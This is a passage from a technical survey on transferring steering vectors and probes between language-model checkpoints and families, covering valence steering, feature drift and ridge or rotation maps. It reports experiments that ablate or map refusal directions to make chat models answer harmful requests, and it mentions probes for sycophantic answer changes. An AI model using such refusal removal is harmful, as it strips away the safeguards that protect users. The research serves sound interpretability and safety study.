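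Their rating sentence would be a good test for the Llama base model, though, because a base model can complete "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". If the backtracking vector lowers the rating, the base model responds to the vector at that layer and dose, and the lack of backtracking would be much more informative.

### Valence vectors across four OLMo-2 checkpoints

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) measured a model's choices rather than how often it writes a certain word. They asked whether those choices follow a feeling induced by steering. They built the vector from short first-person passages, 224 describing positive states such as relief and 224 describing negative ones such as dread. They took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the middle layer and removed the ten main directions of variation in neutral passages.

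In the main experiment, the model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone N1 and Zone W6, six times each, and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steer it during the visits to one zone only. With steering off, they then ask which zone it would like to continue in. The choice margin is

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

where p is the probability the model gives to each zone's name.

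Steering can affect this choice in two ways. It makes the descriptions more cheerful or gloomy, and the model can read them when it chooses. It also changes the KV cache, the stored keys and values for earlier tokens that later tokens attend to. To separate these effects, Berg and Kaiser run the finished transcript through the model again without steering. The margin from this second run measures the effect of the text. The difference in margin between the two runs measures the additional effect of the changed KV cache.

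They then compared four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B (base, SFT, DPO and the final Instruct model), with 80 runs per checkpoint. Instruct generated the transcripts under steering, and every checkpoint processed these transcripts with Instruct's vector added at the same positions. Both effects were small in the base model, grew somewhat after SFT and were close to their final size after DPO.

Using each checkpoint's own vector gave the same pattern. This was almost certain in advance, because the base vector had a cosine of 0.995 with Instruct's. Berg and Kaiser conclude that DPO used a valence representation that already existed.

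The cosines are good evidence that the representation existed before post-training, but they are less surprising than they look because all four checkpoints read the same passages and the vector averages over every token. A cosine near 1 shows that post-training hardly changed how the model represents emotional text at this layer.

### What the text effect reveals about the base model

The effect of the text alone is the most useful clue here, because it involves no steering of the checkpoint under test. In one transcript, Zone N1 is "downright terrifying" while Zone W6 is full of music and laughter. The base model's choices hardly depend on such descriptions even when they are in its context, and the wrong steering strength or layer can't explain that.

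Those two problems could still contribute to the null result for the stored activations, but probably not much. Berg and Kaiser set the full dose to 0.30 of the activation norm for all four checkpoints. They don't say whether they remeasured the norm for each checkpoint, and they calculate it as a root mean square over tokens, which a few outliers can inflate. But in a related experiment, the OLMo model still showed a detectable effect at one thirty-second of full strength. A moderate difference in norms could therefore weaken the effect in the base model, but would be unlikely to hide it.

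They steered only at layer 32 of 64 and did not search for a better layer. The cosines show that the valence direction is present there, but they don't show that the base model's later layers use it.

The prompt is a more plausible explanation. The transcripts are chats, and Berg and Kaiser don't describe a separate format for the base model. Twelve similar turns should help the model pick up the conversation's pattern, even if it doesn't know the chat markers. But the last question is new, and the model has to make its own choice. A base model may simply predict the most recent zone, or one that fits the pattern so far.

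The choice margin has a related weakness. It compares the probabilities of two names, so it can be computed even when the model would almost never answer with either. If the base model gives the two names a combined probability of 1%, the margin may be a poor measure of choice. Reporting the combined probability at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

A third-person story would suit the base model better. In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits as those of a woman called Maya and steered during her visits. In the three chat models they tested, including OLMo's Instruct model, this moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did. So the effect doesn't require the model to be the visitor, and a plain text could end with Maya deciding which zone to return to. I expect a base model of this size would send her back to the pleasant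 one. If it did, the format would mostly explain why the text effect in the original test was small.

The increase from SFT to DPO is easier to trust than the null result in the base model, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints were both trained on chats. But DPO might also widen the differences between answer logits in general. If it doubled every difference, the effect of valence on the margin would double too, with no new connection between valence and choice. Measuring an unrelated choice in the same format would show whether this accounts for the increase.

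### How fine-tuning can change the use of a direction

It is easy to see how a direction could stay the same and acquire a new effect. For a small push, the change in any output score y is approximately

Δy ≈ c · (g·v),

where c is the steering coefficient, v is the vector and g is the gradient of y with respect to the activation at the steered layer. The earlier layers determine v, and g depends mostly on the later ones. Fine-tuning can therefore leave v alone, so that the cosine between checkpoints stays high, and adjust the later layers until g·v is large.

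In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) give broader evidence for this. They trained sparse autoencoders on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. The features still described the chat models' activations fairly well. But on tokens where the two versions' activations clearly differed, the versions shared only 10% to 50% of their active features.

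To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues looked for features that were more active on harmful than on harmless instructions. They made two lists of the top 64 features, one from the chat model's activations and one from the base model's, using the base model's dictionary for both. Only five features were on both lists. From each list, they built the best approximation to the chat model's refusal direction and tested it in the chat model.

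| Features chosen by activity in | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Almost all answers to harmful requests were safe before ablation. Directions that the autoencoder learned from the base model can therefore control refusal in the chat model, though the ones that harmful requests activate in the base model mostly cannot. The second list was fitted with the same procedure and did much worse, which makes it less likely that an arbitrary set of 64 features would have worked.

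The small overlap between the lists may exaggerate the change. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its template and the base model's at a line break after the instruction, so some features may differ because of position and format. They also steered only the chat model, so the experiment can't show whether these directions affect refusals in the base model.

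Combining the two checkpoints would test more directly whether fine-tuning changed only how the model uses a direction. In the backtracking case, a researcher could run layers 1 to 10 of the base model, add the vector, and pass the result to layers 11 to 32 of the distilled model. If fine-tuning changed how the later layers use the direction, this hybrid should backtrack more when steered, while the reverse hybrid, with the distilled model's early layers and the base model's late ones, should not.

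### Showing that the base model is steerable at all

Neither study included a positive control for the base model, meaning a vector known to steer it under the same conditions. Without one, we can't tell whether this direction in particular has no effect on the base model or whether no vector could have steered it in this set-up.

The backtracking study already has a candidate, a vector that Ward and colleagues built from the sentences in which the distilled model sets up a problem. They used it only as a control in the distilled model. If it made the base model restate problems more often at layer 10, with the same strength and prompt, then the norm, layer and format would no longer be good explanations for the null result. The measurement problem would remain, because base models probably restate problems much more often than they write "Wait".

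The control for the valence study should resemble the test as closely as possible. Berg and Kaiser built vectors for three other contrasts, including large versus small. In OLMo's Instruct model, steering toward "large" while the model answered a question about its surroundings moved the answer by 4.1 nats, and steering toward "small" moved it by 1.8 nats the other way. Running the same test in the base model would show whether that model responds to steering at this layer and dose.

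But that control is easier than the valence test, because the vector is still active when the model answers. A fairer control would add the "large" vector during the visits to one zone, switch it off, and then ask which zone was larger. The effect would have to last in the KV cache and influence which of the same two names the model chooses. If the base model passed this test and still didn't choose zones by valence, the claim that post-training created the connection would be much stronger.

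The control also provides a scale for comparing checkpoints. The invented numbers below are effects on the choice margin, in nats per unit of dose.

| | Base, valence | Instruct, valence | Base, control | Instruct, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection specific to valence | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Base model responds weakly to everything | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

In both rows, the base model shows 10% of Instruct's valence effect. In the first row, it shows 80% of Instruct's control effect, so the weak response is mostly specific to valence. In the second row, it also shows only 10% of Instruct's control effect, so the weak response is not specific to valence.

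A null result also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the effect is 0.1 in the base model and 2.0 in Instruct. If the base model's 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3, we can rule out a base effect larger than about 15% of Instruct's. With an interval from −1.5 to 1.7, the result would still not be significant, but the base model could already have most of the effect.

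## Learned affine maps between checkpoints

When a copied vector fails even with a suitable strength, prompt and layer, a researcher can fit a map that predicts the target's activations from the source's, then apply the map to the vector. Most published tests of such maps connect different models, such as a small and a large one, and only a few connect checkpoints of one model. The tests on different models are still relevant because they show how much a map can achieve when the models share no weights.

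### Fitting the map

Both models read the same texts, and the researcher records a source activation h_S and a target activation h_T for each token at the chosen layers. Ridge regression then finds the matrix A and the offset b that minimize

Σ ‖h_T − A·h_S − b‖² + α‖A‖²,

where the sum runs over the paired tokens. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large entries in A, and the researcher usually chooses its weight α by testing on texts left out of the fit. After subtracting each model's mean activation, let C_SS be the sum of h_S·h_Sᵀ over all tokens and C_TS the sum of h_T·h_Sᵀ. The solution is

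A = C_TS (C_SS + αI)⁻¹,
b = (mean of h_T) − A·(mean of h_S).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, on 12,800 neutral texts. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two maps at once, one in each direction, and added a penalty when one failed to undo the other. They paired a fixed source layer with the target layer whose activations correlated with it most. Other methods pair layers by relative depth or, like the one from Sudakov and colleagues, mix several source layers.

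### Steering vectors and probes follow different rules

Let v = m⁺ − m⁻ be a difference of mean activations from the source checkpoint. The map predicts that the corresponding target means are A·m⁺ + b and A·m⁻ + b. The offset b cancels in their difference, which is A·v, so a steering vector should be multiplied by A without adding b.

Chen and colleagues leave out the offset for this reason, and *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (2026) also applies its map without the fitted mean. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give the mapped vector as A·v plus the offset. This adds the same offset to every behaviour's mapped vector, and the offset can be about as long as a whole activation, while a difference of means is often much shorter. Their mapped vectors worked, so the offset may have been small in their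 models. Steering with the offset alone would show whether it contributed.

A probe needs another rule, because it computes a score, w·h_S, instead of moving the activation. If A has an inverse, then h_S = A⁻¹(h_T − b), and the same score in terms of the target's activation is

w·h_S = (A⁻ᵀw)·h_T − constant,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The probe's weights therefore transform by the inverse transpose. The constant shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their order. One check on both rules is that (A⁻ᵀw)·(A·v) = w·v, so adding the mapped vector changes the mapped probe's score as much as adding the original vector changes the original score.

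Inverting a fitted matrix magnifies its errors, and the inverse doesn't exist if the models have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker instead fit a second map from target to source and multiply the probe's weights by that map's transpose.

An example with two coordinates shows the difference between copying and mapping. Suppose the target's activations are the source's rotated by 90 degrees, tripled and shifted by (5, 2), so that (x, y) becomes (5 − 3y, 2 + 3x). In the source, the average activation is (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, so v = (2, 0). The corresponding target averages are (2, 11) and (2, 5), so the native vector is (0, 6).

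| Vector added to the target | Value | Angle to native vector |
|---|---|---|
| Copied v | (2, 0) | 90° |
| A·v | (0, 6) | 0° |
| A·v + b | (5, 8) | 32° |

The copied vector has no component along the native one, so a larger coefficient wouldn't help. Adding the offset also means that steering toward a behaviour and steering away from it are no longer opposite directions. −v becomes (5, −4), which is 97 degrees from (5, 8) instead of 180.

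A probe with weights (1, 0) becomes (0, 1/3). Its scores for the two groups of texts still differ by 2, as in the source. If the researcher used A by mistake, the weights would be (0, 3), which would make the scores nine times too large but rank the texts in the same order.

That mistake matters more when the map stretches coordinates unequally. If the map stretches the second coordinate tenfold and leaves the first unchanged, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while a probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1). The two vectors were identical before the map and are 79 degrees apart after it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on real models by deliberately using the wrong rule. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86–91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC under the probe rule, but between −10% and 17% under the steering rule. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma lost almost all of their effect under the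 probe rule.

### Where the fit goes wrong

A map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million weights. Without a penalty, determining them requires at least 4,097 independent tokens, and estimating them well requires many more because neighbouring tokens give similar activations. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens, and Chen and colleagues used up to about 92 million. A map fitted on few texts also covers only part of the space. With one token from each of 600 sentences, and the averages subtracted, it can carry at most 599 independent directions and sends everything orthogonal to them to zero.

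Fitting the map on the texts that define the behaviour creates a worse problem. Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector from 256 prompts and fits the map on the same 256 activations with hardly any penalty. The map has enough weights to reproduce every target activation exactly. It therefore also reproduces the difference between the average activations of the two groups of prompts, so A·v equals the native vector whatever the source model represents. Even an untrained network could serve as the source if its activations on the prompts were linearly independent. A stronger penalty weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

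Ridge regression also shortens the mapped vector, more along some axes than others. If the source's activations have a total squared variation of s along one of their main axes, a penalty of α multiplies the map's output for that axis by s/(s + α). If the correct map is the identity and α = 30, the factor is 0.97 for an axis with s = 1,000 and 0.25 for an axis with s = 10. A vector with equal parts along both axes then turns by 31 degrees. Rescaling the vector to the target's activation norm restores its length but doesn't correct its angle. Directions that vary little in the fitting text shrink the most, and the direction for a rare behaviour may well be one of them.

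Because the error is squared, outlier tokens can dominate the fit, and the map may then predict the first token well and most others badly. The simplest solution is usually to leave such tokens out.

The pairs also have to match token by token. Two checkpoints of one model normally split text in the same way, but if only one gets a chat template before the text, its tokens shift, and pairing tokens by position compares different words. Even with the right pairs, only one checkpoint has the template's system prompt in its context. Running both checkpoints on identical input avoids both problems. Models from different families split text differently, so Sadeghi and Becker use only the last token of each text.

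Template tokens are hard to handle when fitting a map. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on web text and left out all special tokens. When they later moved vectors for following formatting instructions between the Gemma 2 2B and 9B chat models, the results were much weaker than for base models. They had extracted those vectors at the last token of a templated prompt, and they suspect that the map had never learned to translate activations that depend on template tokens. Fitting the map on conversations would test this, but those conversations might include the behaviour under study.

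### How flexible the map should be

| Map | Fitted numbers at 4,096 dimensions | Differences it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1 | overall length |
| Rotation | 8.4 million | turned coordinates |
| Affine map | 16.8 million | turned, stretched or mixed coordinates, and a shifted mean |
| Nonlinear autoencoder | depends on its size | curved relationships as well |

Multiplying the vector by a scalar has the same effect as using a relative coefficient. If the vector works in the second checkpoint with no other change, its direction is the same in both checkpoints and the test is still one of direct transfer.

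Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation. It decomposes C_TS into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain matching directions in the two models and Σ contains their strengths, then discards Σ and uses UVᵀ. The result preserves lengths and angles, though it may include a reflection. A rotation equals its own inverse transpose, so steering vectors and probes can be mapped with the same matrix.

A map that predicts activations better doesn't always transfer directions better, as the tests of MATCHA suggested. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. Ridge, kernel and neural maps, fitted on up to 20,000 sentences, predicted the target's activations on that text better than a rotation did, but probes moved through them worked less well. For example, a prompt-injection probe, tested on prompts worded differently from its training data,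 had an AUROC of 0.85 with a rotation and 0.81 with ridge. Alpman and Altun attribute the difference to uneven shrinkage, which they estimate distorts directions by a factor of three to seven.

They also found no correlation between how well a probe transferred and the share of its weight inside the directions that 600 sentences could cover. This ruled out an explanation that had seemed at least as plausible, since they had expected probes to fail when much of their weight lay outside those directions.

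Ridge seems somewhat better for steering. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared the two methods on 56 ordered pairs of base models from different families. They took their vectors from the Jacobian lens, which finds the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to write a particular word. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they steered the target model separately with the mapped vector and with its own vector, then compared how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed.

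At middle layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 with ridge. At late layers, it was 0.72 and 0.78. Combining the rotation with rescaling along each model's main axes raised its correlation to 0.84 at middle layers and 0.77 at late layers, so ridge's advantage comes almost entirely from rescaling. Shuffling the word pairs before fitting the rotation made the correlation zero or slightly negative.

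*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) seems to contradict Alpman and Altun's result. Across 20 pairs of models, ridge had an average R² of 0.343, while a rotation averaged −0.557. R² is the share of the variation in the target's activations that a map predicts, and it is negative when the map does worse than always predicting the average. But R² also falls when the predicted activations have the wrong length. If a rotation matched every direction perfectly but the source's activations were 2.25 times as long as the target's, R² would be 1 − 1.25² ≈ −0.56. Steering vectors are rescaled anyway and don't need the offset, so this result is weak evidence against using rotations for them.

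Murphy and Brostow suggest one reason a rotation does so well. A network that normalizes its residual stream before every layer can be rewritten in rotated coordinates without changing its output, but stretching them unequally would change what the normalization does. The angles between directions within one model are therefore not arbitrary. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why two independently trained models should agree on those angles.

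A nonlinear autoencoder can correct more differences between checkpoints than an affine map can, but it has no single matrix to apply to a vector. If f is the map, adding v to a source activation h translates to a change of f(h + v) − f(h) in the target, which depends on h and can differ from token to token. A more flexible map can also contribute more to the result itself, which makes a successful transfer harder to attribute to anything the source model represents.

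### Steering vectors moved between different models

Chen and colleagues gave the most detailed results for a single behaviour, the language of a model's answers. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a vector in Gemma 2 2B from 100 sentences and their English translations, mapped it into Gemma 2 9B, and counted how often the larger model answered 163 English prompts in that language. They recomputed the steering strength in the 9B model, so only the vector's direction came from the 2B model. The table gives a selection of the results, in percent.

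| Language | 2B, native vector | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector mapped from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 9 | 69 |
| Dutch | 67 | 9 | 53 |

A mapped vector can fail even when the target model has a working direction for the same concept. Both models have a Greek direction that works, but the mapped one does almost nothing, so the map must have lost it. Transfer was better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the web text on which Chen and colleagues fitted the map. A map fitted on text with very little Greek has little information about where Greek should go. Similarly, if a refusal vector fails after being mapped with a map fitted on encyclopedia articles, the failure alone doesn't show that post-training replaced the vector.

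French has the opposite problem. The mapped vector looks far better than the native one, but only because the native one hardly worked. Chen and colleagues summarized transfer as the ratio of mapped to native performance, capped at 1, so French counts as a complete success. The absolute figure is more useful here, since 69% is a large effect from a starting point near zero.

Bello and colleagues moved a vector that reduces refusals between the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They report that it had the same effect as a native vector, whether they fitted the map on pretraining text alone or on a mixture that included chat data. This agreement matters because pretraining text should contain few refusals to fit the map on. But each average is over 15 responses. If half of them are refusals, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so the experiment could fail to detect that a mapped vector is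 considerably weaker than the native one.

Their second test used multiple-choice questions. At each steering strength, they correlated the model's preference for one answer over the other under the mapped vector with its preference under the native vector, and found high correlations for most tasks. These correlations are not strong evidence of transfer, because both runs use the same model and questions, so the correlation would be perfect even if neither vector did anything. Subtracting the unsteered preference from both before correlating them would fix this.

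Sadeghi and Becker avoided another common problem by comparing steering vectors at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed predictions on unrelated sentences. Mapped vectors for truthfulness and sentiment had 44–93% of the native vectors' effect. Mapped probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, a larger share than the steering vectors kept of their effect in 11 of 12 cases. But AUROC can hide losses when the native probe is nearly perfect, and on a scale without that ceiling the probes kept a larger share in only 9 of 12 cases. The maps also predicted activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than on neutral text (R² of 0.13–0.47, compared with 0.48–0.70), so errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect.

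A single direction can transfer even when most of the activation doesn't. *VERS* (2026) used ridge maps and a direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to steer larger Qwen3 models. Steering shortened their reasoning and reduced passages expressing doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with the strength tuned for each model. The study also tried to reuse a tool, trained on the small model, that describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the descriptions. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation in the small model, but only 33–39% in larger ones.

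*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) reports win rates of 71.0% for translated vectors and 68.0% for native ones across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The baseline was 65.7%, so even the native vectors had little effect. The translated vectors' apparent advantage over native ones was not significant (p = 0.14), and Agarwal scored the translated vectors at whichever positive strength worked best for each pair.

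The clearest negative results concern behaviour that depends on the model. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict when a model would change its answer to agree with the user. A difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.78 in its own model and 0.71 after transfer. They attribute 31% of the loss to the models changing their answers on different prompts, which no map could repair. Base and chat checkpoints may also differ in which prompts change their answers. Alpman and Altun also tried to write rotated activations or weights back into a running model, but preliminary tests failed the criteria they had set in advance, and they limited the study to probes.

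### Maps between checkpoints of one model

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) studies models fine-tuned separately from one base. Its maps are rotations that only reorder coordinates and flip some of their signs. Across nine fine-tuning runs, it compares matching the base directly to the final checkpoint with finding a small map between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and combining them. It also moves sentiment vectors between the fine-tuned models and compares them with the target model's own vector.

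Mapping vectors through successive checkpoints makes sense when the coordinates change gradually, because neighbouring checkpoints are easier to match than distant ones. But errors can build up. In Alpman and Altun's tests on different models, mapping through one intermediate model usually kept over 95% of a direct map's above-chance AUROC, but only 47% in the worst case. A path through twenty checkpoints has many more steps where errors can arise, although each step should be easier.

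*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) also used a map between a base model and its fine-tuned version, to switch between their behaviours. Its main method was a nonlinear autoencoder. Bello and colleagues note that affine maps gave mixed or negative results in that work, and that its maps were trained on the same data as the steering vectors. This overlap makes successful transfer hard to interpret, for the reason shown in the example with 256 prompts.

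A switch of this kind also provides different evidence from a transferred vector. It replaces an activation in one checkpoint with a prediction of what the other checkpoint would have computed. If the behaviour changes, the first checkpoint's activations contain enough information to predict the relevant part of the second's, but fine-tuning could still have built that part from scratch.

For checkpoints of one model, ordinary ridge regression has an odd default. As the penalty grows, A shrinks toward zero, though the natural first guess is that nothing has moved. A researcher could write A = I + D and minimize

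Σ ‖h_T − h_S − D·h_S − b‖² + α‖D‖²

instead. With a very large penalty, D disappears and the method becomes direct transfer. With a smaller one, the map departs from the identity only where the data support it. This also avoids losing rare directions, because a direction that hardly varies in the fitting text is copied instead of erased. If the activation norms differ, the identity should first be multiplied by their ratio.

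### Recovering a direction is not the same as preserving it

If a learned map turns a source vector into one that steers the target, the target's direction can be recovered linearly from the source. This doesn't show that the original direction survived training.

Suppose, for example, that a base model represents whether a request is harmful but has no mechanism for refusing. Post-training adds a refusal direction, so harmful requests now shift the chat model's activations along both its harmfulness and refusal directions. In the paired activations, the base model's harmfulness coordinate predicts both shifts, so regression maps the base model's harmfulness vector to a combination of the two directions. Adding this combination makes the chat model refuse, so the transfer succeeds even though the base model had no refusal direction to preserve.

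Neutral fitting text reduces this risk, because a refusal direction that never varies in the text can't become part of the map. Some risk remains because the new direction may partly overlap with others that do vary, and ordinary web text now contains some chatbot refusals.

The most extreme evidence comes from Murphy and Brostow, who fitted rotations between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. They used the names of some image categories for the fit and tested on others. Adding a language model's vector for a category to the classifier raised that category's score relative to the rest by 3.10 nats on average, compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation. The effect was positive in all 437 pairs, though only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vectors. The two kinds of model share neither weights nor a type of input, so no direction could have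 survived from one to the other.

A mapped vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker mapped sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The mapped vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's vector, a difference of means, appears to contain a large component unrelated to sentiment, which the mapped vectors lack.

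Showing that a direction persisted requires evidence that doesn't depend on the fitted map, and the best is direct transfer at a matched strength. If that fails, the angle between v and A·v can help. A turn of 10 degrees suggests that the direction mostly stayed where it was, while a turn of 85 degrees suggests that it didn't. Intermediate checkpoints help in the second case. A direction that turns by a few degrees at each checkpoint and steers the model at all of them has probably moved, while one that first appears halfway through post-training is more likely to be new.

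### Controls for a mapped vector

The identity map should be tested first because it leaves the vector unchanged, which makes it the same as direct transfer. If it works as well as the fitted map at the same relative coefficient, the fitted map adds nothing. Both maps need to be tested at the same layers and with the same search over strengths.

Random control vectors should be drawn in the source's space and passed through the map, like the vector being tested. A fitted map sends most inputs toward directions along which the target's activations vary a lot, and steering along those directions may change behaviour more than steering with an ordinary random vector. A random vector drawn directly in the target's space doesn't account for this, so it is too weak a control.

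Sadeghi and Becker used a related control, shuffling the labels before computing the source vector. The real mapped vectors had cosines of 0.53–0.81 with the native ones in 10 of 12 cases. For the shuffled vectors, the 95th percentile of the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the pair and concept. A cosine of 0.6 may therefore be strong evidence for one pair of models and unremarkable for another.

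The fitting text should exclude all examples of the behaviour, not just the exact prompts used to build the vector. For refusal, this means removing harmful requests and refusals, then checking that a few unrelated held-out concepts still transfer. If vectors for German and positive sentiment transfer but the refusal vector doesn't, the map is probably sound. The held-out concepts should be about as rare in the fitting text as the behaviour under test, or the comparison will repeat the problem with Greek.

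The most direct control for persistence is a map from an unrelated model. The researcher extracts a vector for the same behaviour from a model of another family, maps it into the chat model using a map fitted on the same text, and compares its effect with that of the mapped base vector. Vectors from unrelated models reached 44–93% of the native effect in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, so a base vector that reaches 70% after mapping isn't evidence of shared history. If the base vector reached 95% and vectors from several unrelated models of similar ability reached about 50%, the common origin would probably explain part of the difference. Even then, the base model's advantage could come from sharing a tokenizer and training data with the chat model. A second base model trained on the same data from a different random start would be the ideal comparison, where one exists.
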